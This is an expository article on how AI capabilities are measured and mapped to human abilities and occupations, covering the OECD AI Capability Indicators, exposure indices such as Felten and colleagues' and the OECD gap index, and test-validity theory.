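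By contrast, *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) used 122 questions that require an image. In one, the test-taker has to work out how an arrangement of dice looks from above. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, answered 71% correctly in English. Spatial and geometric questions were the hardest, with error rates of 50 to 79% across languages. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are considerably stronger, so this result probably understates what AI could do with such questions in 2026. The forecast for numeracy is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is less complete than for literacy.

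The experts' shorter-term and longer-term forecasts seem to have been less accurate. In September 2022, the four specialists expected that AI would be able to solve the numeracy test within about a year. Six months later, GPT-4 solved only 40% of the PISA mathematics questions. This suggests they expected progress too soon, although PISA is a different test and nobody had adapted GPT-4 to it.

The ten-year forecasts from 2016 were too cautious. Davis, Forbus and Graesser predicted that by 2026 AI would be able to answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. Current models score well above 40% on the hardest text-only questions in PISA.

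Different people made the forecasts, so these results do not show that experts forecast best at five years. The three who looked ten years ahead had given the lowest ratings of AI's numeracy in 2016. They forecast 40% for 2026, although the full panel had rated AI at about 75% on the same questions in 2016. They may have expected slow progress, or they may have applied a stricter standard for what counts as AI solving a question. Organisers can distinguish the two by comparing each expert's forecast with that expert's own rating of current AI, which shows how much progress the person expected.

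## How did the OECD panel build its AI Capability Indicators?

In 2023 and 2024, the OECD combined its earlier lines of work into nine scales called the AI Capability Indicators, which it published in June 2025. Experts described what AI can do at each of five levels, then used the available evidence to decide which level existing systems had reached. They no longer had to imagine how a system might answer a question written for people.

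### From human tests to capability scales

The OECD changed its method partly because of the disagreement over numeracy and partly because tests of literacy, numeracy and science cover few of the abilities people use at work. Benchmarks also leave out many skills, so the OECD chose to use them where they existed and to rely on expert judgement for the rest.

The OECD also wanted governments to be able to follow AI much as they follow inflation or unemployment, through a few figures that non-specialists understand. It planned 5 to 10 measures, each with a few levels and a description of what AI can do at each level. Together, the measures had to cover the main aspects of AI, allow comparison with human skills, and be practical to repeat at regular intervals.

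A list of work tasks would not have met these requirements. The economy has thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, and the OECD notes that AI may affect the skills within a single task differently. The OECD's own occupational study had encountered this problem, and in a second round the experts judged AI separately on several capabilities the OECD had defined in advance. The OECD expected this to help them focus on the technology rather than the details of a particular workplace.

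### Nine domains and five levels

The scales had different authors, several of whom had worked on the earlier studies. Kenneth Forbus, who had rated AI on PIAAC in both 2016 and 2021, wrote the Problem solving scale with Kyllonen. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the metacognition scale.

Level 1 on each scale covers problems that AI researchers solved long ago, where machines are often faster and more accurate than people. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between mark qualitative steps. On the Manipulation scale, for example, the OECD gives these typical tasks:

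- Level 1: moving boxes of cereal from known positions in a warehouse
- Level 2: picking up toy blocks from a table and putting them in a container
- Level 3: setting a table for a meal
- Level 4: unloading a dishwasher
- Level 5: helping a person get dressed

The table shows the OECD's ratings of AI as of November 2024, with the main evidence that the authors of each scale used.

| Domain | Level | Main evidence |
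|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for about 20 types of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Analyses of well-known systems on seven dimensions |
| Problem solving | 2 | Five to ten benchmarks per level, human tests and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | Example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three specialised benchmarks, compared with general ones |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analyses of system designs |
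| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and ratings of 32 component capabilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Literature review, workshops and interviews |

The June 2025 report gives no common formula for combining such different kinds of evidence. The experts who wrote each scale weighed the evidence they had, and 25 outside researchers reviewed the results in late 2024.

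The vision scale has some of the most systematic evidence. Its authors sampled 120 computer vision applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that did their task fairly robustly. Half were at level 2, many others were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4, and none were at level 5. The authors also collected ratings of 32 component capabilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, from their own reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists, and ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers are presumably the weakest source, since they largely reflect what people had already written.

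Both sets of evidence suggested that level 3 was the highest level at which some systems performed robustly, so this became the rating. The rating describes the best dependable systems, while the typical application in the sample was at level 2.

The Metacognition scale uses a method close to the item-by-ability matrix. Its developers estimated how much metacognition and critical thinking each question in three benchmarks demands, then compared these estimates with language models' results. One of the benchmarks, Known Unknowns, tests whether a model can tell if a fact is likely to be knowable. The developers also examined general benchmarks to see whether their estimates reflected metacognition or just question difficulty.

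The panel drew its evidence on knowledge, learning and memory from how systems are built. Level 4 requires a system to learn from its experiences after training. Language models that learn only during training cannot do this, so the panel did not need a test to rule out that level.

Evidence is scarcest at the top of the scales. According to the OECD, the middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but the higher levels include aspects of performance that nobody has evaluated, so experts had to estimate AI performance on them. For example, the expert who wrote the Manipulation scale found no benchmarks that covered levels 4 and 5 comprehensively. The lack of tests matters little while AI systems are far from a level, because their failures are obvious, but it will matter more as they get close.

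### The Language scale

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro wrote the Language scale. They divided language into six dimensions, which become more demanding from level to level. The table summarises the OECD's descriptions of the middle three levels.

| Dimension | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Produces grammatical language | Reliably understands and expresses correct meanings | Interprets context appropriately |
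| Modality | Two modalities, such as text and speech | Most modalities | All modalities |
| Languages | The best-resourced languages | A variety, some with only modest training data | A very diverse set, including some with little data |
| Knowledge | One collection of texts | Several collections | The scale of the whole web |
| Reasoning | Basic problem solving | Some logic, problem solving and social reasoning | Analysis of complex subjects |
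| Learning | Retraining, sometimes with a new architecture | Fine-tuning and later adjustments | Continuous learning |
| Typical task | Parsing sentences | Scoring essays, classifying texts | Dialogue |

To connect these levels to evidence, the authors took half of the roughly 40 task types that researchers use to organise the field. They looked at one or more major benchmarks for each type and judged which level it roughly matched. The OECD published the details in a technical report in November 2025, with a draft Consciousness scale that it had left out of the June release.

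Graham's review in the OECD's 2023 volume is an example of such evidence. It describes the best results as of 2021 on many language benchmarks, including three of the typical tasks in the table.

| Task | Level on the later scale | Benchmark | Best results in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 2 | English Penn Treebank | About 97% |
| Essay scoring | 3 | Automated Student Assessment Prize | Weighted kappa of about 0.80 |
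| Text classification | 3 | GLUE | About 75 to 90% accuracy |

In parsing, a system divides a sentence into grammatical parts, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. In essay scoring, a system marks essays of 150 to 550 words by American students in grades 7 to 10, and researchers compare its marks with human graders' marks. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Text classification includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical or has a positive tone.

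Graham considered AI performance "advanced" on all three tasks, so the scores did not determine which task belonged at level 2 and which at level 3. The scores are also not comparable, because one is a kappa and the others are percentages. The levels depend on what the tasks require. A system can parse a sentence using grammar alone, but it needs some grasp of meaning to mark an essay. Assigning a benchmark to a level is therefore an expert judgement, even when the benchmark has an exact score.

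Graham's review also shows that the levels do not follow the order in which people find tasks difficult. Graham estimated that formal parsing requires specialist language competence in a person, while open-ended conversation requires only below-average competence. Yet the Language scale puts parsing at level 2 and dialogue at level 4. This order makes sense for a scale of difficulty for AI, but it means a level 3 rating does not place a system at the level of an average speaker.

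### Why GPT-4o reached level 3

The experts placed GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, at the lower edge of level 3. According to the OECD, such models had excellent access to world knowledge, worked in many languages, and could improve through fine-tuning. But they were poor at analytical reasoning, could not learn dynamically, and hallucinated, meaning they presented false information as true. The experts still chose level 3 because the models had most of the other capabilities described at that level.

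Dynamic learning should not count against GPT-4o at level 3, which requires only fine-tuning and similar adjustments. Continuous learning first appears at level 4. GPT-4o also arguably met parts of level 4, since it could hold a conversation and had learned from a very large amount of text.

How well GPT-4o met the reasoning requirement depends on the version of the scale. It could plausibly meet the full version, which requires "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning", but by the experts' own account it does not meet the summary table's stronger requirement of "advanced logical and social reasoning ability". Level 3 is a reasonable rating either way, but under the full description GPT-4o seems more securely within that level than the experts' verdict suggests.

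### "Most aspects" or "all aspects"

The OECD's report contains two different rules for awarding a level. In the chapter with the ratings, a system must consistently and reliably have "most aspects" of the capability described. In the chapter on methods, AI that has a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, although any particular system may lack some of them. The OECD explains that the scales reflect the general state of the art.

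The rules can give opposite results. Suppose a level has six aspects:

- If every system has the same four aspects and no system has the other two, AI passes under the "most aspects" rule but fails under the "all aspects" rule.
- If one system has three aspects and another has the other three, neither system has most of them, but AI as a whole has all six. AI then fails under the "most aspects" rule and passes under the "all aspects" rule.

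GPT-4o's Language rating clearly follows the "most aspects" rule. Under the "all aspects" rule, some other system would have to make up for GPT-4o's weak reasoning, and the OECD names no language system that could. It says non-generative systems rank lower, and gives Apple's Siri as an example of a low level 2.

The rating for social interaction is less clear because the OECD puts both ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2, for different reasons. ChatGPT has strong social memory but no body or sense of identity. AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. A reader who sees only the rating could easily assume that one system has all these strengths.

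This resembles the disagreement in the PIAAC studies over whether to consider one system or many. The OECD now openly rates different systems on different scales, but the nine ratings still look like a profile of one system. Language models matched the overall rating in Language and in Knowledge, learning and memory, but not in Problem solving or Creativity. In Problem solving, the level 2 rating belongs to symbolic AI, which follows explicit logical rules and can plan deliveries better than any person. The OECD's blog post about the indicators put language models at level 1. In Creativity, the OECD cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program that found surprising strategies, as an example of level 3, and considers language models typical of level 2. An employer who relied on the overall ratings when considering a chatbot would therefore overestimate it in both domains.

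The Creativity scale is also somewhat inconsistent about this. In one paragraph of its full description, the OECD says that novelty and surprise are apparent in recent foundation models (general-purpose models, including language models). In the next, it says that most generative systems struggle to produce surprising outputs. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), a summary on a European Union skills website, lists creativity among the areas where AI lags, although no domain has a higher rating.

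The Metacognition scale has a smaller discrepancy. It places models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", while the ratings table lists 2. Both models were older than GPT-4o, so not all the evidence was as recent as the November 2024 date implies.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The same level represents different amounts of progress on different scales. The OECD gives hallucination as an example. On the Knowledge, learning and memory scale, hallucinations are expected to end at level 5. The Language scale puts critical thinking at level 5, but the Metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The scales' authors seem to have differed on how hard these problems would be. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the scales.

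Hallucination also affects several ratings. It is one reason GPT-4o only just reached level 3 in Language, and one reason the experts considered language models too brittle for a higher rating in Problem solving. Adding up the nine ratings would therefore count some of the same weakness more than once, and a single improvement in reliability could raise several ratings.

The scales also compare AI with different groups of people, as the OECD acknowledges. In Creativity, level 4 corresponds to the general population and level 5 to world-class creators, such as the writer of an international bestseller. In Manipulation, level 5 corresponds to a skilled human. The Metacognition levels are defined by the demands of a task, without reference to people. The example for level 5 is an assistant that has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse and e-mail it to Jason. The assistant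 must decide how closely a file name has to match and whether it can use the e-mail system. Many office workers could do this, though very few of them could write an international bestseller.

Finally, the way the authors defined the levels tends to keep the ratings low, because they put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and the remaining challenges at the upper ones. According to the OECD, every rating is 2 or 3 as an indirect consequence of this approach.

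An AI's rating depends on where the boundaries between levels are. Suppose there are ten steps between the simplest performance and full human ability, and AI has completed six. If each level covers two steps, AI is at level 3. If levels 1 and 2 cover the first six steps and levels 3 to 5 cover the other four, the same AI is at level 2. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore does not mean that AI has 60% of the human ability, and an average of the nine ratings would have no clear meaning.

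The OECD's blog post says that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales". For 2024, the descriptions of what AI could not yet do support this statement much better than the numbers do. A fixed scale can still show progress over time, as long as its authors do not move the boundaries when AI reaches the upper levels. However, the links between benchmarks and levels may have to change. The Language authors note that a type of task can move to a different level when researchers replace its benchmark with a harder one.

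### What has happened since November 2024

The experts finalised the ratings in November 2024, seven months before publication. They considered an early version of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, and found it too brittle for level 3 in Problem solving. The OECD left stronger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and the AI agents released in 2025 for the next edition.

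The OECD promised the first update for the beginning of 2026. It also planned a monthly survey of AI experts, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, to cover capabilities that public benchmarks do not test. It intended to recruit the experts in 2025 and start the survey in 2026. It planned to hold a workshop in 2026 to choose levels that needed new tests or competitions, and development of these tests would begin in 2027.

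These plans appear to be behind schedule, at least for the update. In February 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and asked for benchmarks and other evidence. It listed keeping the indicators up to date as one of the project's two priorities for the year. In June 2026, the project's web page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no new ratings, survey results or benchmark workshop. The most recent publication, from May, was an exposure measure that applies the indicators to occupations. The OECD could have held the workshop or recruited experts without mentioning it on the page, but it would probably have posted new ratings there.

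The level 1 rating for language models in Problem solving is out of date. Level 3 includes mathematics and science problems in everyday language, like the word problems on standardised tests for people. Sapenov and Savelka's trial with text-only PISA questions comes close to testing this directly. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 made so few errors that, even if every one had been in mathematics, they would have answered about 92% and 90% of the mathematics questions correctly. To award level 3 as a whole, however, a panel would also need evidence on harder subjects, such as medicine and engineering, and on social and ethical reasoning.

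The evidence on higher levels is less favourable to AI. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six language models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 413 questions about decisions that European executives face. Human evaluators spent more than 4,000 hours judging the answers without knowing which model had written each one. The models did worse than human experts, who solved 92.4% of a separate sample of 33 questions. Mistral Large, for example, solved 18.4%.

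These questions resemble the professional problems at level 4, but they omit an important requirement of that level. A system must notice a problem in a complex social setting and work out an approach to it, but a test question states the problem at the start. Each model also received only a single prompt, with no tools or files, so an AI agent that could look things up and check its calculations might have done better.

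Newer models have appeared since then. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a benchmark of professional tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo scores, a type of rating that chess organisations use to rank players. By the standard chess formula, a lead of 10 points means an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−10/400)) = 51%

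in a direct comparison, so the three models are practically tied. Elo scores show how models compare with each other, but they do not show whether any of them has reached level 4. A panel would have to examine the tasks and the models' answers, preferably alongside the work of human professionals, to decide that.

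## How is a mapping carried over to occupations?

Employers and governments want to know which jobs AI could affect. To estimate this, labour economists combine a mapping from benchmarks to abilities with data on the abilities each job requires, often from the US database O*NET, to produce an exposure measure. The main measures differ in whether they describe AI by its existing applications, by how much research goes into those applications, or by the level AI has reached.

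### Ten applications and 52 abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, built a measure called AI Occupational Exposure, which many later studies use. They started with ten applications of AI, including language modelling, speech recognition and image generation. They then asked workers on an online platform whether each application was related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension or manual dexterity. The share of yes answers, x(i, j), shows how strongly application i is linked to ability j. The exposure of an ability is the sum of its ten links:

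A(j) = Σ x(i, j).

An occupation's exposure is the average exposure of its abilities, with more weight for the abilities it needs most. For occupation k, the formula is

exposure(k) = Σ [A(j) × L(j, k) × I(j, k)] / Σ [L(j, k) × I(j, k)].

Here L is the level of the ability that the occupation requires and I is the ability's importance. Both sums run over the 52 abilities. Felten and colleagues then rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores 0.

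O*NET's analysts rated what each occupation requires, while the survey respondents, who needed no expertise in AI or psychology, linked AI to the abilities. There are only 520 links to judge, so it was practical to ask many people. Seamans (2024) calls this step crowdsourcing, and it is the main difference from an expert panel.

The respondents judged whether an application was related to an ability, but not how well it performed. A program that transcribes speech badly therefore gets the same link to oral comprehension as one that transcribes it perfectly. The ten applications also count equally. As a result, the scores do not change as AI improves unless someone revises the applications or the links. An earlier version of the measure, by contrast, gave higher scores to occupations that rely on the abilities in which AI had advanced most.

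### From benchmarks to work tasks

Tolan and colleagues linked 328 benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities and linked those abilities to 59 general work tasks. The tasks came from O*NET and from surveys of what people do at work, including PIAAC. Researchers from several disciplines judged which abilities each task inherently requires, using a procedure similar to the Delphi method. Tolan and colleagues then used the surveys and O*NET to determine how much each occupation involves each task.

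To describe AI, the model uses research intensity, which is based on how often a benchmark appears in an archive of AI publications and news. Leaving out the steps that put the numbers on common scales, the calculation has three parts:

- AI intensity of ability a: Q(a) = Σ r(a, b) × q(b)
- Occupation k's need for ability a: N(a, k) = Σ m(t, a) × s(t, k)
- Exposure of occupation k: Σ Q(a) × N(a, k)

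In the first line, q(b) is the research intensity of benchmark b, and r(a, b) indicates whether the benchmark draws on ability a. In the second, m(t, a) indicates whether task t requires the ability, and s(t, k) is how much occupation k involves the task. The experts supplied r and m, while q and s came from data.

Linking 59 tasks directly to 328 benchmarks would take 19,352 judgements. Linking both to 14 abilities instead takes 5,418, with 826 for the tasks and 4,592 for the benchmarks. Using abilities also gives an exposure score to tasks for which nobody has built an AI system, as long as some benchmark draws on the same abilities. But this assumes that progress on a benchmark carries over to other tasks that need the same ability, which is often untrue of machines.

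Research intensity is also a poor guide to what AI can do now, though it is better at showing where researchers are looking for progress. Researchers write a lot about problems they are trying to solve and lose interest once they have solved them, as when Vals AI stopped running MMLU-Pro on new models. An ability's exposure score could therefore fall because AI had mastered it.

*Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, presents a version that works in both directions. Users can start from benchmarks and see which tasks they affect, or start from tasks and see which benchmarks matter for them. Starting from tasks could help a panel choose which benchmarks to examine first.

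### The OECD's gap index

In May 2026, the OECD published an exposure measure based on its nine capability scales, the AI Capability Gap index. For each of roughly 900 occupations, the index compares the levels that the work requires with the levels that AI has reached. A smaller gap means higher exposure. The OECD's 2025 technical report had already introduced an "AI Catch-Up Index" that linked the scales to data on occupations.

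The published scores are consistent with a simple sum of shortfalls:

gap(k) = Σ max(0, r(s, k) − c(s)),

where r(s, k) is the level that occupation k requires on scale s, and c(s) is AI's level. An average over the nine scales would not fit. With AI at its November 2024 ratings, a job that required level 5 on everything would have shortfalls of 3 on five scales and 2 on the other four. That makes 23 in total, or about 2.6 on average. But according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026), the index reaches 6.4 for a whole group of occupations. The formula also assumes that a surplus on one scale cannot make up for a shortfall on another. This fits the explanation that a score of zero means AI already matches what the job demands.

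Billing clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers all score at or near zero. The gap is smallest in their group, office and administrative support (0.8), followed by production (2.0), food preparation and serving (2.5) and sales (2.6). It is largest in community and social service occupations (6.4), followed by legal and educational occupations (both 5.8).

As an example of how the index works, the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives tentative levels for one part of a teacher's job, adapting teaching methods and materials to students' needs. This requires a teacher to tailor feedback to students from different backgrounds, respond to their emotions, and work out what is keeping a student or group from understanding.

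| Scale | Level the task requires | AI in November 2024 | Shortfall | Shortfall if AI reaches level 4 in Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 7 | 6 |

If AI already meets the requirements on the other six scales, the gap for this task is 7. Raising AI by one level in Language reduces the gap to 6, but raising it by one level in Vision has no effect because AI already meets the Vision requirement. In general, a one-level rise on a single scale reduces the gap by one point for every job that requires more than AI's old level on that scale, and leaves the gap for all other jobs unchanged.

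A gap of 7 for one task is larger than the average of 5.8 for all educational occupations. The task may be one of the hardest that teachers do, and the group also includes less demanding jobs. The OECD may also have lowered its tentative levels.

The formula also explains why exposure can spread suddenly. Suppose a business analyst needs level 4 in Language and level 3 in both Social interaction and Problem solving. The analyst's gap is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and it disappears if AI rises by one level on all three scales. The same rise still leaves a gap of 4 for the teacher's task. InvestmentNews reports a similar pattern in the actual results, where a one-level rise in AI's cognitive capabilities extends exposure to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences.

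Some of this may already have happened, because the index presumably uses the ratings from November 2024, and language models have since become much better at solving problems. A higher rating in Problem solving alone would reduce the gaps of many occupations.

### Who decides what a job requires?

O*NET does not rate occupations on the OECD's scales, so someone had to judge the level each job needs. Rating 900 occupations on nine scales takes 8,100 judgements, and rating individual tasks would take many more. In 2025, the OECD planned to survey job experts about a representative sample of occupations and tasks, then use AI-based techniques and statistical inference to extend their judgements to the rest. It may have changed this plan before publishing the index.

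The quality of these ratings matters as much as the quality of the AI ratings, because the formula subtracts one from the other. If raters consistently set the requirement on one scale a level too high for production workers, that group's score could be up to one point too high, which is more than the 0.6 points that separate production from sales. If the measure is built as planned, researchers could check it by holding back the experts' ratings for some occupations and seeing whether the statistical method can predict them. A second panel could also rate some of the same jobs to show how much the levels depend on who sets them.

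The sum counts every level as one point, although the levels are not equal steps across the scales. It also gives the same score to an occupation where AI falls three levels short in Social interaction and one where it falls a single level short on each of three scales, but AI may catch up much sooner in the second. The shortfalls on each scale are therefore more informative than the total. The OECD stresses that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision.

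### Why judges can rank high or low

The measures can disagree completely about a job. Judges are among the most exposed occupations on Felten and colleagues' measure, but InvestmentNews lists them among the most protected on the OECD's. The two formulas treat demanding work in opposite ways. As an invented example, suppose written comprehension has an exposure of 6 on Felten and colleagues' measure, manual dexterity has an exposure of 2, and jobs need no other abilities.

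| | Judge | File clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension, level × importance | 5 × 4 = 20 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Manual dexterity, level × importance | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Exposure by Felten and colleagues' formula | (20 × 6 + 1 × 2) / 21 = 5.8 | (9 × 6 + 4 × 2) / 13 = 4.8 |
| Required level on the OECD's Language scale | 5 | 3 |
| OECD gap in Language | 2 | 0 |

The judge needs more comprehension, an ability strongly linked to AI, so Felten and colleagues' formula gives the judge a higher exposure than the clerk. In the OECD's formula, the judge is less exposed because the comprehension the job requires is still beyond AI. Both results can be useful, since the first suggests that AI is relevant to much of a judge's work and the second suggests that it cannot yet do the work as well as a judge. But if a newspaper reports either one as "exposure to AI", readers can't tell which is meant.

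*Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a February brief from the UN's International Labour Organization, found wide variation among exposure measures. Older measures of computerisation and automation suggested that lower-paid workers in routine jobs were most at risk, while more recent measures based on AI capabilities give higher scores to analytical, administrative and managerial occupations. The OECD's index, published three months later, is also based on AI capabilities but only partly fits this pattern, since its most exposed groups include production and food preparation.

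The brief defines exposure indicators as estimates of how far AI can substitute for people in specific tasks. Apart from the focus on tasks, this definition fits the OECD's index fairly well, but it does not fit Felten and colleagues' measure, which does not distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them.

Measures agree more closely on broad patterns. The *Global Automation Atlas* used language models to label 18,797 work tasks, and it reports that the resulting measure reproduces the established aggregate patterns of several older ones, including Felten and colleagues'. This gives some support to statements about the whole economy, but two measures can both rate office work as more exposed than building work and still rate judges differently. The choice of measure also matters outside research, since the US government now has its own classification, the Bureau of Labor Statistics'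 *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

Applying a measure to another country adds uncertainty, because O*NET describes American jobs and a bookkeeper who works with paper records does different work from one who uses accounting software. LIRNEasia (2026), a digital policy think tank, notes that AI's effects also depend on infrastructure, regulation and the amount of informal work.

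### Do exposed workers use AI, or lose their jobs?

Exposure measures describe potential, so the fairest test is whether people in exposed occupations actually use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how they used generative AI in their jobs. They found that exposure scores explained some of the differences in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all. In most of the occupations and tasks where people used AI, fewer than half of the workers did. Workers in very similar jobs therefore differ a lot in their use of AI, and a score for a whole occupation can't predict those differences.

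Some researchers measure AI use from chatbot logs instead of relying on exposure scores. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to compare 321 occupations before and after 2023. They estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations with high AI use, but found no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest for service workers, at 24.3%, while top earners saw no significant effect.

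This result should be treated with caution. Pay for low-wage American workers had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a later slowdown may have little to do with AI. The logs also cover only one company's product. Bick and colleagues found that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. For example, a request to improve an e-mail could come from a worker in almost any office.

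Studies have so far found little connection between exposure to AI and employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* applied the earlier version of Felten and colleagues' measure to 23 OECD countries in the years before ChatGPT and found no clear relationship between exposure and employment growth, although in occupations with high computer use, greater exposure was associated with faster growth. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) applied the newer version to the US labour market and found no clear evidence that the most exposed workers were doing worse than others.

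The most recent evidence is the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026, which draws on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries. It finds no widespread loss of jobs to AI, and few firms say that AI played a major role in reducing their workforce. The risk appears larger for early-career and low-skilled workers and for employees of large firms. An occupation's score is the same for a trainee and a colleague with 20 years' experience, so it would not show any difference in risk between early-career and experienced workers.

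These findings do not prove that the exposure measures are wrong. A zero gap shows that AI could meet a job's requirements, but employers may not adopt it. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, lists reasons why people may keep their jobs even if AI can do many of their tasks, such as customers wanting to deal with a person or lower costs increasing demand. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but there are examples. InvestmentNews cites an economist who says that American diagnostic imaging centres are hiring because cheaper scans have increased demand, while demand for bookkeepers has fallen. For this reason, the ILO warns against treating exposure scores alone as predictions of job losses.

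### Do abilities add up to tasks?

A more basic objection is that a system can have every ability a task requires and still be unable to do the task. A bookkeeper who follows up an unpaid invoice has to read the account, judge whether the customer is in financial trouble, and write a suitable letter. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). None of the three exposure formulas includes this multiplication. They add up abilities, so they cannot show whether a system can use them together.

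The problem is worse when the abilities belong to different systems, as in the OECD's November 2024 ratings for Language and Problem solving. A job with a gap of zero might have needed a system that combined a language model with symbolic AI, which nobody had built.

People who use these measures do not always distinguish abilities from tasks. Eckhardt and Goldschlag explain that a worker is more exposed when AI can perform more of their occupation's tasks, but then present the scores from Felten and colleagues' measure, which does not count tasks.

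Other researchers start from tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) sorts tasks from a British survey of workers into four categories. The first covers tasks that a chatbot can help with directly, the next two cover tasks that also need other software or abilities such as image recognition, and the last covers tasks that AI does not affect. Because the workers reported their own tasks, two people with the same job title can get different scores. An index based on the average worker's abilities in each occupation cannot show these differences.

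The OECD replies that a list of thousands of tasks cannot describe AI progress clearly. A minister can follow nine scales but not 18,797 results. The OECD also argues that human abilities are stable, and it criticises an alternative that links real conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks, because chats cover only part of what people do at work. Its occupational study partly supports its case, since Kalamova, an OECD analyst, reports that the experts disagreed on some ratings when they judged AI on whole tasks.

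This reply is convincing about how to present AI progress, but it does not answer the objection, because nine scales can be easy to follow and still give wrong predictions about particular tasks. The OECD seems to accept that it needs both the scales and task-level detail, since it wants to link its scales to the tens of thousands of tasks in O*NET and its European counterpart. It also wants to ask people in each occupation whether systems for a task already exist and whether society wants AI to do it.

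Researchers could test the link between abilities and tasks directly by having AI systems attempt tasks with small and large gaps and asking people in the occupation to judge the results. If the systems often failed at tasks with no gap, the scales would be missing something the work requires. If they often succeeded at tasks with large gaps, either the required levels would be too high or the AI ratings too low.

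## When is a mapping valid?

A panel can agree on which abilities a benchmark draws on, and economists can build an exposure measure from the panel's answers, without anyone checking that the answers are right. Checking them requires evidence for a particular interpretation of the benchmark scores, such as "this benchmark measures reasoning". Testing specialists have disagreed since the 1950s about what that evidence must show.

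### Four accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with attributes that have no accepted direct measure, such as anxiety. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with career goals, which suggests that it measures anxiety rather than ambition.

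For a reasoning benchmark, researchers would have to state in advance what should and should not be related to reasoning. They might predict, for example, that high-scoring models also do well on unfamiliar logic puzzles, and that giving a model more facts barely changes its score. If a prediction fails, the benchmark, the theory of reasoning or the experiment may be at fault, so a single failure rarely shows whether the benchmark measures reasoning.

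Cronbach and Meehl also set rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct, using the fact that a squared correlation gives the share of variance two measures have in common. Their example was a creativity test, but the same numbers work for reasoning. Suppose a reasoning benchmark correlates at 0.40 with a test of pure knowledge. If reasoning is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variance in scores comes from something other than reasoning, which leaves at most 84% for reasoning. If the benchmark also correlates at 0.60 with a different, imperfect measure of reasoning, a tentative lower limit for reasoning's share is 0.60² = 36%.

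Testing specialists long treated a test's content, its power to predict an outcome and its link to a construct as separate types of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that all of these, along with the consequences of using the scores, are evidence for one overall judgement about what the scores mean. On this view, besides getting experts to agree that a benchmark's questions look like reasoning problems, researchers must also examine how models reach their answers, whether the results hold in other settings, and what happens when people act on them.

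Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) offers a way to set priorities in this long list. Testers write out every inference between the answers and the intended use, then look for the weakest. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's approach, describes four steps: from a performance to a score, from single scores to overall performance on the test, from the test to real life, and from there to a decision. The chain from an item to a job in the first section has the same form. Under Kane's approach, the evidence that a reasoning benchmark needs depends on its use. A researcher comparing two models can stop early in the chain, but a law firm deciding which work to hand over also needs evidence for the later steps.

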